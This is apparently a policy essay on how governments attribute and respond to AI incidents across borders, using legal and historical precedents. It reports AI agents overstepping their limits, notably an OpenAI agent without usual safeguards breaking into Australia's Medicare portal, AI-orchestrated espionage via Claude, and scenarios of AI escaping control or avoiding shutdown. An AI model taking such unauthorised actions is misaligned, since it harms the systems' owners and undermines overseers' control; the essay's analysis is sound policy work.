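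A dispute in July 2026 began in a similar way, although it concerned copying rather than an incident. American officials accused Chinese companies of large-scale distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. Bessent wrote that "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table". American companies cannot export to firms on the Entity List without a licence. China's commerce ministry accused Washington of "AI hegemonism" and promised "all necessary measures" (TAG24's *China slams US over "AI hegemonism" and forced labor tariffs, vows retaliation*). According to Xinhua's *La Chine exhorte les Etats-Unis à cesser de menacer de sanctions* (2026), the ministry also argued that the Chinese models had come out at about the same time as the American ones.

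On 8 September three American agencies repeated the charge and added that the companies had potentially acted "with Chinese government awareness" (The Straits Times' *US’ Bessent warns ‘nothing would matter’ if China wins the AI race*). Beijing called the accusations unfounded. Less than three weeks later, Trump and Xi still agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, so mutual accusations do not rule out a modest agreement.

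It is also unclear how much blame for an incident would add to an existing rivalry. The United States began restricting sales of advanced chips to China in 2022, before any of these incidents. AsiaOne reported Bessent as saying that China now orders few of the chips it is still allowed to buy because it is trying to develop its own. An incident could give officials a new justification for restrictions they already wanted.

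### Why a culprit might accept new rules

A government under pressure may prefer a rule that applies to every country over being singled out. On 5 May 1986, nine days after the Chernobyl explosion, the G7 leaders rebuked the Soviet Union for failing to inform other countries. The same statement called for a convention requiring all its parties to report nuclear accidents. On 14 May the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, accused Western governments of exploiting the accident, but he also proposed an international early warning system. That September, the Soviet Union signed two conventions, one on early notification of nuclear accidents and one on assistance after them.

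Moscow could no longer deny the accident, and Gorbachev wanted better relations with the West. Moscow also gave up little by accepting the conventions, which did not restrict Soviet reactors or make it pay for damage abroad. Western governments made accepting easier by asking for a duty that would also cover their own reactors.

Accusers could offer a similar bargain after an AI incident by asking every country to report serious failures. The country responsible would have much more reason to resist a demand that it alone stop training, since its rivals could then overtake it.

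A country that leads in AI may also feel less pressure to concede. In May 2026, Bessent said he did not think there would be talks with China about AI if China were ahead, according to AsiaOne's *US, China are discussing AI guardrails to safeguard most powerful models*. Bessent is an American official assessing his own country's strength, but Gorbachev negotiated from a weaker position than Washington believes it has.

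### How governments attribute an attack to a state

Attributing an attack to a state usually starts with technical evidence. In the refrigerator case, the French cybersecurity agency pointed to the hackers' digital infrastructure, a connection to a propaganda outlet and traces of Farsi. The Paris prosecutor added that some internet addresses led to devices in Iran, according to 世界新聞網's *美財長指法國超市冰箱遇駭用中國AI模型*. Such clues can mislead, because hackers can borrow foreign words and route attacks through computers in other countries. In August 2025, Chinese officials publicized a claim that the US government had attacked China through Germany, South Korea, Singapore and the Netherlands (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson’s Remarks on cases of cyberattacks*, 2025).

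Intelligence analysts then weigh the clues against motives, past behaviour and secret sources. They usually state how confident they are in their conclusion. In American usage, "high confidence" means that good evidence supports a judgement, but the judgement can still be wrong.

Next, ministers decide whether to name the state. They may decide not to, for fear that the state will retaliate or that publishing evidence will expose their sources. France named Iran. American officials suspect Iran of similar attacks on shops at US military bases, but the Pentagon has not even confirmed that these were cyberattacks, KJZZ reported. A government's silence is therefore weak evidence of how much it knows.

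The last step is to decide whether a state is legally responsible. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, completed its articles on state responsibility in 2001. The articles are not a treaty, but courts often treat them as a guide to customary law, which binds states even without a treaty. Under the articles, a state commits a wrongful act only if the conduct is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations. Conduct that is clearly attributable to a state may still breach no obligation. For example, many lawyers think that international law does not generally prohibit peacetime espionage.

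The conduct of a state's agencies and armed forces is attributable to the state. Article 8 extends this to private people who act on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. The International Court of Justice interpreted control strictly in 1986. It found that the United States had trained, armed and financed the contra rebels in Nicaragua, but it did not attribute their abuses to the United States without proof that it had effective control over the operations in which they were committed.

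Governments can usually expel diplomats or refuse to sell chips without proving that anyone broke international law, so they can impose sanctions on a country they blame for an AI incident long before lawyers establish who was responsible. They need legal attribution if they want compensation, or if their response would otherwise be unlawful.

### Why a private company's AI fits the test badly

No American official is known to have told OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face, and the government's power to regulate OpenAI is not control of the attack. The same reasoning would apply to a private Chinese company, though American officials might argue that its ties to the Communist Party put it under state control. Article 8 also refers to a "person or group of persons", and an AI system is neither. Lawyers could focus on the people who ran the system, but they may find that nobody ordered what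 it did.

The law covers military AI better. Under Article 7, a state remains responsible when its armed forces exceed their authority or disobey instructions. If American troops had boarded the Chinese ship, the United States would have been responsible even though a chatbot had misled them.

A duty of due diligence would help when a private company causes the harm, because it requires a state to take reasonable steps to prevent harm from its territory. In 1946, mines in Albanian waters damaged two British destroyers and killed more than 40 sailors. The International Court of Justice could not establish who had laid the mines, but in 1949 it held Albania responsible because Albania must have known about them and had not warned the ships. A government could likewise be responsible for ignoring a dangerous AI system that a company was running on its territory, even if the company's actions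 did not legally count as the government's.

This duty would have achieved little in July, when even OpenAI was slow to realise what its agents had done. A duty that covers only what a government knows may even encourage governments not to look. If it also covered what a government should have known, officials would have a reason to make companies report incidents. The analyst Paul Triolo says the US-China incident channel would need such reporting too (VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*).

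States disagree about whether due diligence is a binding rule for cyber operations. In 2015 experts from 20 governments, including the United States and China, agreed that states should not knowingly let others use their territory for wrongful cyber acts, but only as a voluntary norm. A treaty could make that norm binding and specify what a government must do about AI companies.

### The dispute over the origin of COVID-19

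COVID-19 shows how an unresolved cause can make a rivalry worse. The virus may have passed naturally from animals to people or escaped from a laboratory in Wuhan. In March 2020 a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman suggested that the US Army might have brought it to the city. Trump began calling COVID-19 the "Chinese virus". When Australia called for an independent inquiry, the Chinese ambassador warned that consumers might boycott Australian goods. In May China imposed tariffs of about 80 per cent on Australian barley, officially because of unfair pricing.

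In 2021 a joint study by the World Health Organization (WHO) and Chinese experts called a laboratory accident an extremely unlikely origin of COVID-19. The WHO's own director-general said that possibility needed further investigation, and 14 governments complained about delays and limited access to data. A WHO advisory group reported in June 2025 that most of the available evidence favoured an animal origin. The group could not rule out a laboratory accident because China had not supplied the information it requested.

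The Option Space considers the uncertainty about COVID-19's origin a notable barrier to the kind of rapid technical cooperation that followed Chernobyl. But the United States and China were already in a trade war when the pandemic began, so it is hard to say how much the dispute over its origin further hindered cooperation.

WHO members nevertheless agreed in December 2021 to negotiate a treaty, and they adopted the Pandemic Agreement in May 2025. They did not have to settle where COVID-19 came from, because the text deals with future outbreaks. China supported it. The United States had announced in January that it would leave the WHO, partly over the organization's handling of COVID-19, and stayed out of the final talks.

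States can agree on rules without agreeing on who caused the harm, but a major power may not join. The pandemic agreement can still help its members share information and medicines. But a limit on training AI would be much less effective without the United States, because many of the leading developers are American.

### GTG-1002

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic discovered that hackers were using its Claude model to try to spy on about 30 organizations, including technology companies and government agencies, and a handful of the intrusions succeeded. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the most important steps.

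Anthropic attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it called GTG-1002. It expressed high confidence but did not explain how it had identified the hackers, as The Star's *Anthropic says Chinese hackers used its AI in online attack* (2025) pointed out. A company may have good reasons to keep its detection methods secret, but outsiders could not check the claim without that explanation. Anthropic had also publicly supported limits on chip sales to China, which gave Beijing an easy reason to question its motives.

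When asked about the report on 14 November, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Lin Jian said he was not familiar with the details. He called such accusations groundless, said that China fights hacking, and rejected "smears under the pretext of cybersecurity" (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on November 14, 2025* (2025)).

In Washington, the report led to a congressional hearing on 17 December. In his opening statement, the Republican chairman, Andy Ogles, described China and Russia as adversaries investing in AI for strategic advantage and said the hearing was "not about slowing innovation". The Democrat Shri Thanedar attacked Trump's decision to let Nvidia sell advanced chips to China, according to the transcript in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026). Both men emphasized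 the foreign threat, although the hackers had used an American model.

There is no public sign that the episode led to talks with Beijing. When the two governments discussed AI the following May, American officials talked about terrorists and criminals instead.

### American agents and dangerous Chinese models

Chinese state media also described the Hugging Face attack in national terms. In *Who's watching the machines?* (2026), the state magazine Beijing Review blamed models "powered by American OpenAI technology" and claimed that Chinese security technology had "neutralized" the incident. Hugging Face said it had used a Chinese model in its defence, but OpenAI ended the tests itself. The article also mentioned the reported use of AI in a US military strike in Venezuela.

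Its conclusion was more conciliatory. It criticised the whole AI industry for putting speed before safety and argued that no country or company could build an effective defence alone. Beijing could use an American failure both to embarrass Washington and to argue for international rules, particularly if it wanted a larger role in writing them.

In a speech on 12 November, Bessent used the French attacks to argue that Chinese models were dangerous because they lacked guardrails. He did not name the model he blamed, according to Báo Mới's *Mỹ cáo buộc mô hình AI Trung Quốc*.

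Bessent's accusation might be right, since hackers can remove the safeguards from a model they have downloaded. But France had publicly blamed Iran without mentioning Chinese AI, and Bessent gave no technical evidence. Hu Qimu, a Chinese professor, said the accusation could become a pretext for suppressing China's AI development (Global Times' *US uses French supermarket cyberattacks to smear Chinese AI*). Two weeks before the speech, China's security ministry had cited the same attacks when advising companies to choose strong passwords and keep industrial controls off the open internet. Bessent's claim made this practical warning part of the dispute between the two countries.

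Even so, a week after the speech he attended Trump's meeting with Xi and praised the understanding on military AI. Officials can accuse a rival in public and still negotiate with it, though they may find it harder to defend concessions at home.

### Could an incident really be no one's fault?

Failures by both American and Chinese AI would make it harder for either country to blame the other. If agents from both countries broke into foreign networks in the same week, each government would have evidence about its own systems as well as its rival's. The two failures would need to be similar and close together in time. If they were months apart, people would probably blame one country for the first, and the second might only start an argument about which was worse. The developers that disclosed the unauthorised actions of 2026 are American, so Beijing can still treat the problem as foreign.

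Governments could still disagree about who was to blame if the harm came from an open model shared across countries. Suppose an American hospital downloaded a Chinese model, a French contractor modified it, and the model then damaged hospitals in several countries. Washington could blame the Chinese developer for releasing the model, while Beijing could blame the contractor's changes. An incident would look more like nobody's fault if developers in both countries had used the same component without knowing it was flawed.

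Ordinary software has already had a crisis of that kind. In November 2021 an engineer at the Chinese company Alibaba discovered a serious flaw in Log4j, a free program that companies around the world used to keep records of what their software did. He told the volunteers who maintained it, and after the flaw became public in December, companies in China and the United States rushed to fix it. China's industry ministry punished Alibaba's cloud division for not reporting the flaw to it promptly, and an American government board reviewed the episode. No treaty followed. Each country could repair its own computers and change its own rules without one. Having no rival to blame removes one obstacle to an agreement, but it doesn't give governments a reason to need one.

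### What a joint investigation could settle

Air accident investigations offer a model for establishing causes without deciding guilt. Under international aviation rules, the country where a plane crashes normally leads the inquiry, and the countries that designed, built, registered and operated the plane can all take part. The purpose is to prevent further accidents. If the refrigerator attacks had been investigated this way, France could have led the inquiry and China could have sent experts to examine the claim that a Chinese model was involved.

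An example with invented numbers shows why it matters who investigates. Suppose certain digital traces appear in 90 per cent of attacks by a particular state and in 10 per cent of attacks by others. A government that thought the state 50 per cent likely to be guilty should raise its estimate to 90 per cent when it learns of the traces. A more sceptical government that started at 10 per cent should raise its estimate to 50 per cent. But if the sceptic thinks the accuser would report such traces half the time even if the state were innocent, its estimate should rise only to about 17 per cent. Investigators both governments trusted could remove that suspicion, although the sceptic would still think the state only 50 per cent likely to be guilty.

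A joint inquiry may not be independent. In the WHO's 2021 study of COVID-19's origins, Chinese scientists made up half the team and Chinese authorities controlled much of the data. Even a more independent inquiry may not persuade the accused state. After a missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over eastern Ukraine in 2014, a Dutch-led investigation identified the type of missile. Russia disputed the findings and vetoed a UN tribunal to prosecute those responsible.

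Investigators of an AI incident would also need access to company records and perhaps to the model itself. The outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack spent six days at OpenAI, but a Chinese team would probably not get the same access. Trump said in September that the United States was too far ahead to share its technology and that "I'm not looking to open it up", according to CBS News. Experts from a third country might be acceptable if they examined only preserved records and the model's behaviour, without copying its weights. This would be easier to arrange after an accident at a civilian company than after a suspected attack, where the evidence might also reveal how a government spies.

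## Does the harm have to cross borders?

Governments argue over which country is responsible for an AI incident mainly when the harm crosses a border. A government can pass a law against harm that its own companies cause at home. It needs a treaty only for harm that comes from abroad or that it cannot stop alone. This is one reason Three Mile Island led to American reforms while Chernobyl led to international conventions. It is also one reason mutual restraint was worth only half as much in the two-state model when each state suffered only the disasters it caused.

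Suppose one country's AI companies cause $100 million of harm a year, $60 million at home and $40 million abroad, and a safety rule would prevent all of it. If the rule costs $50 million a year, the country gains by adopting it even without foreign pressure. If it costs $80 million, the country loses $20 million by acting alone, although the world as a whole gains $20 million. A treaty is useful for rules that cost between $60 million and $100 million, because other countries can offer something in return for adopting them. If all the harm fell at home, the country would gain from any rule that cost less than $100 million and wouldn't need a treaty to adopt it.

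The example ignores competition from less regulated rivals, which can make a government want a treaty even about domestic harm.

### The smelter at Trail

In the 1920s and 1930s, fumes from a lead and zinc smelter at Trail, British Columbia, drifted into Washington State and damaged crops and trees. Farmers there had little recourse because Canadian courts would not normally hear claims over damage to foreign land. In 1935 the two governments signed a convention that sent the dispute to arbitration. Canada agreed to pay $350,000 for damage up to the end of 1931, and the tribunal later awarded another $78,000.

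In its final decision in 1941, the tribunal limited the smelter's emissions. It also held that no state may use its territory, or let others use it, in a way that causes injury by fumes in another state, if the consequences are serious and the evidence is clear and convincing. This holding grew into a broader principle that lawyers call the no-harm rule. The rule requires due diligence, so a state can comply even if some harm occurs.

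The rule against causing transboundary harm doesn't fit AI well because it developed from pollution cases. The International Law Commission's 2001 articles on preventing such harm cover only activities that risk significant harm through their physical consequences. An AI system that shut down a foreign power grid might qualify, but one that read a foreign government's files probably would not.

The two governments in the Trail smelter dispute also had similar interests. Smoke from Detroit blew into Ontario, so each could expect to be the victim in one case and the polluter in another.

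### How harm from AI travels

Harm crosses borders most directly when an AI agent acts on computers in another country. By October 2026 OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about security incidents involving unintended actions by its agents, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Once the developer notices this kind of harm, it can stop it without outside help, but the victim's government can only strengthen its own defences or put pressure on the developer.

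A model can also harm people in many countries at once, as a widely used chatbot could by giving dangerous medical advice. But each government can restrict the service on its own territory. In January 2026, Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, after users made sexualised images of real people with it.

Countries also depend on cloud services hosted abroad. In October 2025 a software fault at Amazon's data centres in Virginia disrupted websites around the world, including those of British banks. An AI system with permission to change the settings there could do similar damage, though AI did not cause this fault. Foreign governments could not have repaired it, but they can require banks to keep a second cloud supplier.

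Governments depend on one another most when model weights have been copied, because a ban in one country does not stop someone in another from using a downloaded model against the first.

### An American agent in an Australian health portal

Medicare is Australia's universal health insurance scheme. Services Australia, the agency that runs it, had a website where researchers could look up aggregate statistics. On 18 June 2026, early on 19 June in Australia, an OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that it was an internal agent without the usual safeguards and that it had already failed to get non-public data from another Australian health body.

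The agent found a way to run commands on the Medicare server. It read parts of the site's program files and settings, got a list of files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had opened patients' records. The company told Services Australia about the breach on 10 September, nearly three months after it happened.

The Medicare breach crossed a border more plainly than most incidents. An agent from OpenAI, an American company, entered an Australian government system without permission, and the company admitted it. But Richard Marles, Australia's deputy prime minister, called the impact "relatively minor" (Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*). By contrast, a 2024 attack on MediSecure, an Australian prescription service, exposed the data of around 12.9 million people (Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal*,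 2026). What the Medicare breach revealed about AI agents alarmed Australians more than what the agent took.

### What Canberra asked for

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained directly to OpenAI's Sam Altman about the breach and the late notice. On 6 October a parliamentary committee questioned the company in Sydney. Altman declined to appear, and chief strategy officer Jason Kwon apologised in his place, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). Kwon promised that OpenAI would notify affected organisations even before it fully understood an incident. The week before, the company had reported another intrusion to the New South Wales government within 48 hours, and Kwon said it would support a legal duty to disclose (KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*).

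Australia asked much less of the United States, at least in public. Before the breach became public, Albanese had called for the United States and China to agree on an AI pact similar to the nuclear non-proliferation treaty (Information Age's *Albanese backs global push for tighter AI safeguards*). Trump then told the UN General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI. Albanese told reporters he would "wait and see" what Trump and Xi agreed (AAP News' *'Wait and see': PM unfazed by Trump call to let AI rip*). He is not known to have demanded compensation or American restrictions on OpenAI. The two governments were already at odds over Australia's rules for social media companies.

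At the United Nations, Australia asked for cooperation in general terms. On 21 September it joined more than 20 countries in a statement that AI must remain under human control. The breach may have strengthened Albanese's case for signing, since his office had learned of it two days earlier, but the leaders of Finland and Norway had initiated the statement. On 24 September he cited the breach in his speech to the General Assembly and argued that countries could meet such challenges only together (Infobae's *Albanese reclama ante la ONU "salvaguardas" para la IA* (2026)). He is not known to have taken the matter to the Security Council or an international court.

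The firmest results were domestic. On 10 November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review and announced a new AI safety regulator with the power to impose penalties. Officials will also consider making it a criminal offence to fail to prevent harm by an AI model, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. Some headlines made these plans sound more definite than they are. The review asks the government to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026)) and sets no start date (EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026)).

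### Why a breach across borders led to domestic law

Australia could put pressure on OpenAI without the US government's help. OpenAI wants to do business in Australia, and Australian law can require incident reports and safety tests as a condition of doing so, whereas the smelter at Trail had little to lose in Washington State. Albanese also wanted to attract AI investment (The Straits Times, *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push*, 2026), which gave him a reason to settle the matter with the company.

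The United States had little reason to offer a treaty. Autonomous agents had also broken into American government sites, including the Securities and Exchange Commission's, according to FBC News' *Government's AI hack reveal all in the timing* (2026), but Washington can deal with American companies' failures at home by itself. Australia has no comparable developer whose agents are likely to trouble Americans, so the two governments cannot expect their roles to be reversed later, as Canada and the United States could in 1935.

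This is a general problem for AI treaties. The countries harmed by foreign AI may want a treaty most, but it needs the consent of the countries where the developers are. If the agent had taken the medical histories of millions of Australians, Australia would surely have pressed harder, but it would still have needed something to offer the United States in return.

### Criteria for an international response

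*Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026) proposes eight criteria, narrowed down from 27 possible considerations. An assessor applies them in order to decide whether to escalate an incident to bring in other countries, send them an alert, or take no international action. These criteria, which set aside the alleged ricin plot in India because nobody had confirmed AI's role, date from a few months before the Medicare breach.

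The assessor first asks whether AI was a cause and whether the incident falls within the framework's scope. Some events then trigger immediate escalation, before anyone has confirmed harm. These include expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, the theft of a dangerous model's weights, and an AI system's escape from its developer's control.

For other incidents, the assessor checks whether the event belongs to a wider pattern and rates the harm on a five-level scale. Harm above the threshold justifies escalation wherever it occurs. Lesser harm can qualify if countries need to work together to stop it spreading, or if it is irreversible and has consequences abroad. A near miss can justify an alert if it reveals a weakness that matters to other developers or countries.

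Gomez and colleagues tried the criteria on ten documented cases, and also varied details such as the number of countries affected.

| Incident | Result | Where the harm or danger lay |
|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 espionage campaign | Escalate | Several countries |
| Sexualised images made with Grok | Escalate | Many countries separately |
| Psychological harm among chatbot users | Escalate | Many countries separately |
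| Russian military intelligence's AI-generated fake news | Escalate | Foreign audiences |
| Russian propaganda planted in AI training data | Escalate | Users of ten major chatbots |
| Exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents | Alert | One platform's users |
| AI coding agent's public attack on a software maintainer | Alert | One person |
| Alleged ricin plot in India | Discard | India |
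| Israeli military's AI targeting systems | Discard | Gaza |
| OpenAI's alleged failure to warn police about a future school shooter | Discard | One school |

The other two discarded cases, the targeting systems and the school shooting, failed an early check, as the ricin plot did. The targeting systems were a test case for excluding military uses, and that exclusion would also remove the false report about the Chinese ship. In the school shooting, OpenAI's systems might have helped someone detect the danger, but they did not help cause it.

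The results for Grok and for psychological harm are the most relevant to whether harm has to cross borders. At the peak, thousands of unconnected Grok users were making about 6,700 images an hour. No single image would have justified an international response, and much of the harm probably stayed within one country, but together the images counted as a single severe incident.

The test covers only ten cases, and Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that other assessors might judge them differently. The two Russian cases are also not fully independent, because they share an entry in the public AI Incident Database.

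According to *When should an AI incident trigger an international response* (Gomez and Machado, 2026), the criteria are meant to identify incidents that require coordination across borders. Harm can cross a border without requiring such coordination. The harm from the Medicare breach crossed a border, but OpenAI could stop its agent without any government's help. Judged alone, the breach would probably have warranted only an alert. The case for escalation is stronger if an assessor groups the breach with the incidents at the other organisations that OpenAI notified, or decides that the agent had escaped its developer's control.

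### How health officials make the same decision

The International Health Regulations offer a binding precedent. Governments must always notify the WHO of a few diseases, such as smallpox. For other events, officials ask whether the effect on public health is serious, whether the event is unusual or unexpected, whether there is a significant risk of international spread, and whether there is a significant risk of restrictions on travel or trade. If they answer yes to any two of these questions, they must notify the WHO within 24 hours of making the assessment.

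A government therefore has to report a serious and unusual outbreak even if it seems unlikely to spread abroad. A risk to other countries is required only later, when the WHO's director-general decides whether to declare an international emergency.

Both systems have automatic triggers, and neither requires officials to establish intent before they act. But they treat novelty differently. If the four questions were adapted to AI, the Medicare breach would probably have required notification, because it was unusual and the company's agents were also entering other systems. Gomez and colleagues excluded novelty as a separate criterion because they did not think it was enough to justify escalation. The health rules do not treat it as enough either, but they do count it. Counting it for AI could lead to far too many reports, because so much in AI is new.

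The larger difference is that the health regulations already bind nearly every state and name the body that receives reports, while the AI criteria are a proposal and no organisation has the WHO's role for AI. Health ministries can also gather evidence from their own hospitals, while governments often depend on the developer for evidence about an AI incident.

### When the same harm happens at home in many countries

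Harm that occurs separately in many countries can also lead their governments to adopt new rules. From the late 1950s, companies in dozens of countries sold thalidomide, a German sedative that caused severe birth defects in about 10,000 children. National authorities had allowed its sale, and each could ban it without foreign help. Governments then tightened their drug laws one after another. The United States did so in 1962 even though its regulator had never approved the drug. The six members of the European Economic Community adopted a binding directive on medicines in 1965, but no worldwide treaty followed.

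Tobacco did lead to a binding agreement, although smoking mainly harms smokers and the people around them. WHO members adopted the Framework Convention on Tobacco Control in 2003, and more than 180 parties have since joined. Cigarette smuggling and advertising crossed borders, and health ministries wanted support against a global industry. No single incident prompted the treaty, which came nearly 40 years after the US Surgeon General's 1964 report on smoking. The United States signed it but never ratified it. Repeated domestic harm can therefore lead to a binding agreement, though perhaps too slowly for AI.

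A law in one large market can spread faster than a treaty. Training a frontier model is so expensive that a developer would usually rather train one model that satisfies the strictest important market than train several. A European rule about training or safety tests could therefore protect people in countries that never passed it. Rules about what a chatbot may show its users spread less easily, because a company can switch features off country by country.

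A developer is more likely to comply with a costly law in a larger market. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a testing law costs a developer $200 million a year. The developer will comply to protect $2 billion of annual profit in Europe, but it may leave Australia if it earns only $50 million there. But once it has met the European law, it might comply with an Australian copy for another $5 million. Smaller countries therefore have a good reason to copy larger countries' laws.

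Something like this may already be happening. Australia is considering obligations for AI companies, including publishing safety frameworks and promptly reporting incidents (UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents*). California's law and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI already contain similar duties, though the resemblance does not prove that Australia copied them. An exact copy might fail to address the problem Australia wants to solve. The EU's AI Act defines a serious incident by results such as death, serious harm to health or irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and the Medicare breach probably caused none of these. The Australian review's recommendation explicitly includes "misaligned behaviour or agentic cyber incidents".

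Access to its market gives a government useful leverage only over companies that want to sell there. It would have little effect on a military laboratory, or on someone abroad who had downloaded a model and had nothing to sell. To act against them, the government would still need help from the state where they were working.

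## Can a near miss or a demonstration do the work of a disaster?

States have sometimes agreed to binding limits on a danger before they could identify anyone it had killed. The best-known case is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limited the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. It followed a scientific discovery and, unlike the nuclear conventions of 1986, restricted an industry's products.

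### What the ozone hole added

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, would rise into the upper atmosphere and destroy ozone. With less ozone, more of the ultraviolet radiation that causes skin cancer would reach the ground. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978, but the industry resisted wider controls for a decade. In May 1985 Joseph Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone above their station had fallen by about a third. NASA's satellite readings confirmed the loss and showed that it covered an area the size of a continent. In September 1987, 28 months after the British report, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, which required industrial countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of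 the century.

Much of what the treaty needed was already in place. The UN Environment Programme had brought governments together on ozone for years, and they had signed a framework convention in March 1985, two months before Farman's paper. DuPont, the largest producer, knew of possible substitutes but had little reason to develop them while CFCs were cheaper. In 1986 it backed international limits, which would create a market for the substitutes and bind its foreign competitors too. The Reagan administration, which usually opposed regulation, supported a strong treaty, partly because Secretary of State George Shultz found the science convincing. The treaty also restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, which gave countries that bought or sold them a reason to join.

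The hole may have contributed less to the treaty than its fame suggests. When governments signed, scientists had not yet proved that CFCs caused it, and research aircraft were still collecting the decisive measurements over Antarctica. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later wrote that the delegates therefore did not base their decisions on the hole. It probably did more to strengthen the treaty later. In 1990, after scientists had established the cause, the parties agreed to phase out the main CFCs completely and created a fund to help poorer countries.

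A chemical company that stopped selling CFCs could sell a substitute to the same refrigerator makers, but a developer forbidden to train a more capable model has no harmless product of equal value to offer. Rules on containment are closer to the ozone case because a company can sell much the same agent with better safeguards, and firms that already have those safeguards would gain if their competitors had to pay for them too.

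### A near miss can look like a success

The Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962 is the strongest case of a near miss leading to a treaty. Kennedy and Khrushchev both knew how close they had come to war, and within ten months their governments had agreed to set up the Washington-Moscow hotline and signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Negotiators had worked on a test ban since 1958, and fallout from testing had already alarmed the public, so the crisis gave new momentum to an effort already under way.

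People often take a near miss as a sign that they are safe. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, argued that organisations fail to learn from near misses because they count them as successes and feel safer afterwards. In their first study, students and NASA staff rated a manager whose space mission had succeeded, failed, or escaped failure by luck. They rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one. In a later experiment, Dillon and Tinsley gave everyone the same data on past failures but told only one group about earlier near misses, and that group chose the riskier option more often.

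Expertise does not seem to prevent this. Newswise's *Disaster Near Misses Can Produce Sense of Security* reports that in the same researchers' later studies of floods and hurricanes, both professional risk experts and members of the public took fewer precautions after a near miss.

Recording only the outcome of a near miss is a mistake, because it leaves out evidence about the risk. Suppose an official thinks an AI agent's escape rate in test runs is equally likely to be 20 per cent or 2 per cent, and that nine in ten escapes do no harm, purely by luck. One harmless escape should raise the official's estimate of the chance that the rate is 20 per cent from 50 to 91 per cent. If the official learns only that the same run caused no harm, the estimate should fall slightly, to 49.5 per cent.

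The way a near miss is described can reverse its effect. In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) asked people to make hypothetical decisions about a household in a hurricane's path, a cruise, and an oil rig threatened by a storm. People took more risk when they saw a near miss as a disaster that did not happen, but were more inclined to protect themselves when the description drew attention to the harm that had almost occurred. Dillon-Merrill, in *How near misses influence disaster decision-making*, calls these "resilient" and "vulnerable" near misses. She believes near misses change how people picture a hazard's consequences without much changing how likely they think it is.

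Real behaviour is less clear-cut than questionnaire answers. In 1996, people in South Carolina evacuated for Hurricane Bertha, which missed them. Dillon-Merrill cites a study which found that this unnecessary evacuation had only a minor effect on whether they left when Hurricane Fran approached weeks later. She also notes that researchers had yet to study what a group decides when some members have had resilient near misses and others vulnerable ones. Two governments negotiating after an AI incident could be such a group.

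The false report about the Chinese ship can be described in two ways. The Pentagon could say that the system worked because its officers caught the error in time, while CNN's source said the report "almost started a war". A government that wants an agreement should therefore explain which safeguard failed and what would have happened if the last safeguard had failed too.

### Which results would change sceptics' minds?

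A demonstration does not depend on luck, because researchers can choose what to test and when. The best evidence on whether it would persuade doubters comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, which brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics in April and May 2023. Nine of the sceptics were "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting world events. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report that the median sceptic initially put the chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse, at 0.10 per cent, while the median concerned participant put it at 25 per cent. After eight weeks of reading and argument, the medians were 0.12 and 20 per cent.

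The participants also forecast how they would respond to particular events by 2030. In these forecasts, the evaluation result that would most reduce the groups' disagreement was a finding by METR (then called ARC Evals) or a similar body that leading AI models could, outside the laboratory, copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off.

| Event by 2030 | Sceptics' estimate of its chance | Sceptics' risk estimate if it happens | Concerned group's risk estimate if it happens |
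|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, gain resources and avoid shutdown | 1% | 1% | 25% |
| AI kills large and growing numbers of people in two separate events | 0.25% | 1.3% | 17% |
| The median superforecaster puts the risk of extinction from AI at 5% or more | 5% | 1% | 28% |
| Four peer-reviewed papers show AI pursuing sub-goals such as gaining resources | 14% | 0.15% | 21% |

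An evaluation in which nobody died would have nearly the same effect on the sceptics' estimate as two lethal disasters, and either would raise it at least tenfold. This is good evidence that a demonstration can sometimes persuade people as much as a disaster would, at least if they are thoughtful and follow the subject closely.

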